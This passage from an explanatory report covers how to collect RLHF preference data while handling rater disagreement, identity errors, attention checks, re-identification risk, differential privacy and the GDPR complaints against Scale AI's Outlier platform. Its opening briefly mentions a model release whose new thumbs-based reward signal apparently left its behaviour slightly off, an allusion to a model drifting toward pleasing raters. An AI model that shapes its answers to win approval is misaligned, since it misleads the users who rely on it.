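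Before the release, a small user trial seemed positive, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's user trials are measured partly by thumbs ratings, so this one may have had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Having users and trained raters judge the same responses before adding the new signal could have shown where their preferences differed.

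## Collecting enough identity information without exposing raters

Most methods for handling disagreement require linking the judgments that came from the same person, but hardly any require knowing who that person is. A data collector can therefore leave out names and lose very little. But outsiders can sometimes still work out whose record it is, and this gets easier as the record gets longer.

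### How long a pseudonym should last

A collector can give each rater a new random code for every sitting. These session codes are enough to form linked pairs and, if raters answer several questions per sitting, to sort them into types. With timestamps, they also show whether answers shift during a long sitting, the kind of change that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is about. They can't show whether a rater's preferences change between sittings, because the codes don't link one sitting to another.

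A project code stays the same for all of a rater's work on one dataset, so it supports panels and personal reward models. If every project uses different codes, a buyer of two datasets can't match raters by code. The collector can create these codes by computing each one from the account name and a secret key that differs between projects. Anyone with the key can reconnect codes to accounts, so the collector should store the key separately from the judgments.

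PRISM-X needed identifiers that lasted two years, but a developer who only wants to find types can use much shorter-lived ones. In the joke example, four choices can be enough to identify someone's type, so the collector could change everyone's code after perhaps twenty judgments. This would mainly protect prolific raters, whose long histories are the easiest to recognize. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a long tail of people who completed many more. If someone had three codes, each would need a weight of one third so that they didn't count as three people.

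Codes do not correct errors in the underlying accounts. Ana would get two codes because she has two accounts, and Ben's evening judgments would be stored under hers.

### Dividing a budget of 10,000 judgments

Judgments are expensive. The company that supplied Community Alignment's annotators set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on country and education. Suppose a collector can afford 10,000 judgments and has many jokes that divide people exactly as the original one does, so nobody has to see the same question twice. The table compares ways to spend that budget. Chance errors are standard errors. Those for the average gap assume the developer knows that there are two types but not how common they are or what they prefer.

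| People | Judgments each | Chance error in the joke's share | Chance error in the average gap | Expected raters from a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 points | Not identifiable | 100 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.6 points | Not identifiable | 50 |
| 3,333 | 3 | 0.7 points | 0.17 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.8 points | 0.07 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 points | 0.09 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 points | 0.23 | 1 |

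Asking 10,000 people once measures the joke's share most precisely, but five judgments per person is about the best choice for measuring the average gap. With more judgments per person, the main source of error is having too few people. A sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from a 1% minority. Real raters would probably need to answer more than five questions, because there may be more than two types of rater and many comparisons don't distinguish between the types.

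The collector can ask some people more questions than others. If 9,000 people answer once and 500 answer twice, the error in the joke's share stays at about 0.5 percentage points. About 143 of the 500 linked pairs would contain opposite choices, compared with about 250 if everyone were undecided, so linking a tenth of the answers is enough to show that people really disagree. To estimate the average gap, the collector could ask 400 people five questions each and 8,000 people one each. The chance error would be about 0.17, small enough to tell −0.5 from zero, and only one rater in 21 would have a linked history.

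Those 400 people should be a random sample, because volunteers will probably not include the people with the most to fear from being recognized. Asking people to choose among three responses would add information about disagreement without linking any of their answers.

The collector must also decide how many people judge each comparison. With ten raters per comparison, the budget covers only 1,000 comparisons, and chance alone could still put each vote share off by 16 points. Shirali and colleagues' method for training directly on the average reward needs a judgment from every type of rater on every comparison. If the collector picked panels of three raters at random, 34% of them would include nobody who finds the joke offensive. Choosing panels by type requires prior information about the raters, which could come from the questionnaires that Shirali and colleagues suggest, but detailed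 questionnaires make people easier to recognize.

### Checking whether raters are paying attention

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can detect careless raters. In its model, a rater considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. The company can have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count how often the rater and expert agree, but careful people can disagree with an expert, and many comparisons are close calls. On three of the paper's four datasets, even the best possible test would take roughly 100 to 500 expert-checked judgments per rater. A company that could afford this could pay the experts to do the rating instead.

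They recommend asking each rater some questions twice instead. The probability that the two answers match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the probability that even a careful rater ends up guessing. If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful gives matching answers 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of questions does so 86% of the time. With 100 repeated questions, a cut-off between these rates would misclassify about one rater in twenty.

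The formula depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so the collector can't use repeated questions to distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who is undecided. In the joke example, careful raters who find the joke offensive would repeat their choice 96% of the time, those who mildly enjoy it 61%, and random clickers 50%. A bonus for consistency would therefore reward people for having strong preferences. For quality checks, the collector should repeat comparisons that nearly everyone finds easy, and save divisive ones for measuring disagreement.

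There may also be no clear line between good and bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how consistently people rated harmfulness across similar questions. Most people were more consistent than random answers would be, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters. This is a reason to give inconsistent raters less weight in quality estimates rather than remove everyone below a cut-off.

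### Measuring identity errors in a verified sample

To estimate how many judgments are misattributed, a collector can pick some at random and immediately ask whoever is using the account to prove they are the account holder. The collector only needs to store whether each check passed.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 10% of judgments are misattributed, 900 checks would give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point. In the joke example, an estimate of 9% would lead to a corrected average gap of −0.43, and an estimate of 11% would lead to −0.61, both reasonably close to the true −0.5. The checks should cover many accounts, because if someone has taken over a whole account, ten checks on it reveal little more than one.

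Refusals make the error rate less certain. If 5% of people refuse the check and 8% of the others fail it, the true error rate could be from 7.6% to 12.6%. The collector should also report failures separately for each group of raters, since uneven errors can bias the average in either direction.

A wider account audit would also look for people with several accounts, which matching payment details can reveal, and for accounts shared by several people, which work around the clock suggests. The audit can turn this evidence into a probability that each judgment has the right account. A mixture method can use that probability as a weight, so the training team never has to see the payment details.

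### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, over Outlier, the annotation platform whose verified accounts AlgorithmWatch found for sale. noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and calls its biometric checks invasive (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Two of the complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Each was filed on behalf of an individual worker, according to Rijo (*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026).

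The complaints make three main allegations:

- Outlier ran advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices. The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor activity and keyboard input, and Reuters reported that the filings it reviewed mentioned as many as 19 trackers, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).
- Workers had to go through repeated biometric identity checks by the verification company Persona.
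- Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for copies of their own data.

Scale AI denied the allegations the next day. In a statement to Reuters quoted by EconoTimes, it called them "unfounded and inaccurate" and said its practices are disclosed and require consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson said contributors themselves activate a separate tool that records screen activity on some projects.

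*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) cites published company policies under which Outlier may keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction. On monitored projects, the screen tool can take an image about once a minute. The tool's notice gives "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as Scale AI's legal basis for the monitoring under the GDPR. This basis requires weighing the company's needs against workers' rights. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but they then can't do paid work on those projects. When Popular AI published the article on 3 November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

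Because people trade accounts, a platform has reason to repeat face checks after sign-up. It is hard to see how advertising trackers that send page details to a social network would help identify the person making a judgment. If the goal is only to estimate how many judgments are misattributed, random checks on a sample are enough. A platform that wants to stop fraud has a stronger case for checking everyone, but it could still delete the images after each check.

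### When identification drives raters away

Stricter identification can also make the data less accurate, because some people will leave. Suppose identity checks eliminate every error in the joke example, but half of the people offended by the joke refuse to take part. Their share of the raters falls from 30% to 18%, and the average gap becomes +0.12, so the developer would wrongly include the joke. Misattributing 10% of judgments would do less damage, giving an estimate of −0.16. The checks do more harm than that misattribution if more than about 30% of the offended people leave.

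Weighting can correct for some departures, but people may also change their answers when they think someone could identify them. A rater who worries about an employer or a government might pick the safe answer every time. The record would be consistent and correctly attributed but would not reflect the rater's preferences.

### Recognizing people from their judgments

Removing names does not always prevent identification. The best-known example is a set of film ratings that Netflix published without its subscribers' names. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

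Knowing which questions someone answered may be enough to identify them in preference data. Suppose 2,000 people each judge five comparisons drawn at random from 1,000. If a rater mentions two of those comparisons online, there is a 96% chance that nobody else judged both. Anyone with the dataset could then find the rater's code and read the other three judgments. The collector could reduce this risk by dividing the comparisons into 200 fixed sets of five and giving each set to ten people. Each comparison would still get ten judgments, but the rater's record would be one of ten possibilities, or fewer if the person searching also knew some of the rater's votes.

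Text often reveals more about raters than votes do, because people mention their jobs, towns and illnesses when they write their own prompts. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* found that even annotators' explanations of their labels can hint at who wrote them. Software can remove some identifying details. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tests such tools on records that each contain one direct identifier and five indirect ones, and measures how often re-identification still succeeds. The ranking of four representative tools stayed the same across different risk thresholds, so a collector could use a test like this to choose a tool. The benchmark covers only text, and even a perfectly cleaned comment would still be attached to a set of judgments that could identify the rater.

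### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from a result. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

The simplest version protects each judgment before it reaches the collector. The rater's device flips the choice with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), so nobody can be sure what the rater chose. Because the collector knows this probability, it can correct the overall share for the flips, but the estimate becomes less precise. For a nearly even question such as the joke comparison, the loss of precision is as follows:

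| ε | Judgments flipped | Unaltered judgments that 10,000 protected ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 600 |
| 1 | 27% | 2,140 |
| 2 | 12% | 5,800 |
| 4 | 2% | 9,290 |

At ε = 4, the recorded choices are almost as useful as the real ones, but the protection is weak. Seeing a recorded choice of A multiplies the odds that the rater really chose A by 55.

Linked data lose much more precision, because a flip in either judgment can hide the connection between them. At ε = 1 per judgment, 500 linked pairs measure disagreement about as precisely as 23 unprotected ones. The privacy loss also adds up over a person's judgments. If someone answers five questions and the total ε must stay at 1, each answer gets an ε of 0.2. The device then flips 45% of the answers, and 10,000 judgments measure the joke's share about as well as 100 unprotected ones would. The design that best recovers the average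 gap is therefore one of those that lose the most precision when protected this way.

A collector that raters trust can keep their true judgments and add noise only to what it publishes. At ε = 1, with one judgment per person, the published number of people who chose the joke would typically be off by 1.4. That hardly matters among 10,000 people, but in a group of ten it shifts the share by 14 percentage points. A reward model contains far more information than one count, so protecting raters generally takes more noise. The privacy guarantee also limits how much a few people can change the model, which makes a rare preference harder to learn.

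### Protecting minority raters

People with unusual preferences often gain the most when a developer can distinguish between types of rater, since training on pooled feedback may ignore them. They are also easier to identify. A sample of 1,000 people contains about ten members of a 1% minority. If the dataset also lists sex and five age bands, each combination of sex and age contains an average of one minority rater. For someone whose judgments reveal their religion or sexuality, being identified could be much worse than getting a slightly less suitable chatbot.

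This conflict is less severe than it looks, because the developer needs to know only the raters' types, and the danger comes from identifying individuals. A collector can record which judgments came from the same rater and leave out names, exact ages and other details that the analysis doesn't need. Where possible, it can infer types from the judgments instead of asking people about their religion or politics.

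Once the developer has estimated the types, it can replace each person's code with the probability that they belong to each type and delete the original links. These probabilities should be rounded so that many people share the same values. The developer can still train a reward model for each type, but nobody could check whether one of the types was spurious, try a different number of types, or invite the same people back. The collector also couldn't find a person's judgments if that person asked for a copy or for their deletion. Keeping the links for a fixed period, long enough for an independent team to repeat the analysis, would avoid some of these problems. Deleting data doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

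Access limits can protect the links while they exist. The collector could publish the judgments without codes and keep the linked version on its own computers, where approved researchers could run analyses but not download individual records. Such systems often withhold results for groups below a minimum size. A system with a minimum of 20 would withhold results for the ten minority raters, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model served them.

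Recruiting more people from the minority would help with both problems. With 100 of them instead of ten, the developer could estimate their preferences better and publish results for the group, and each person would be harder to pick out. The developer would give each of them a smaller weight so that the group still counted as 1% of the population. But the collector would first have to find them, which may mean asking many people a sensitive question. The collector can ask it in a separate screening survey and delete the answers of everyone it does not recruit.
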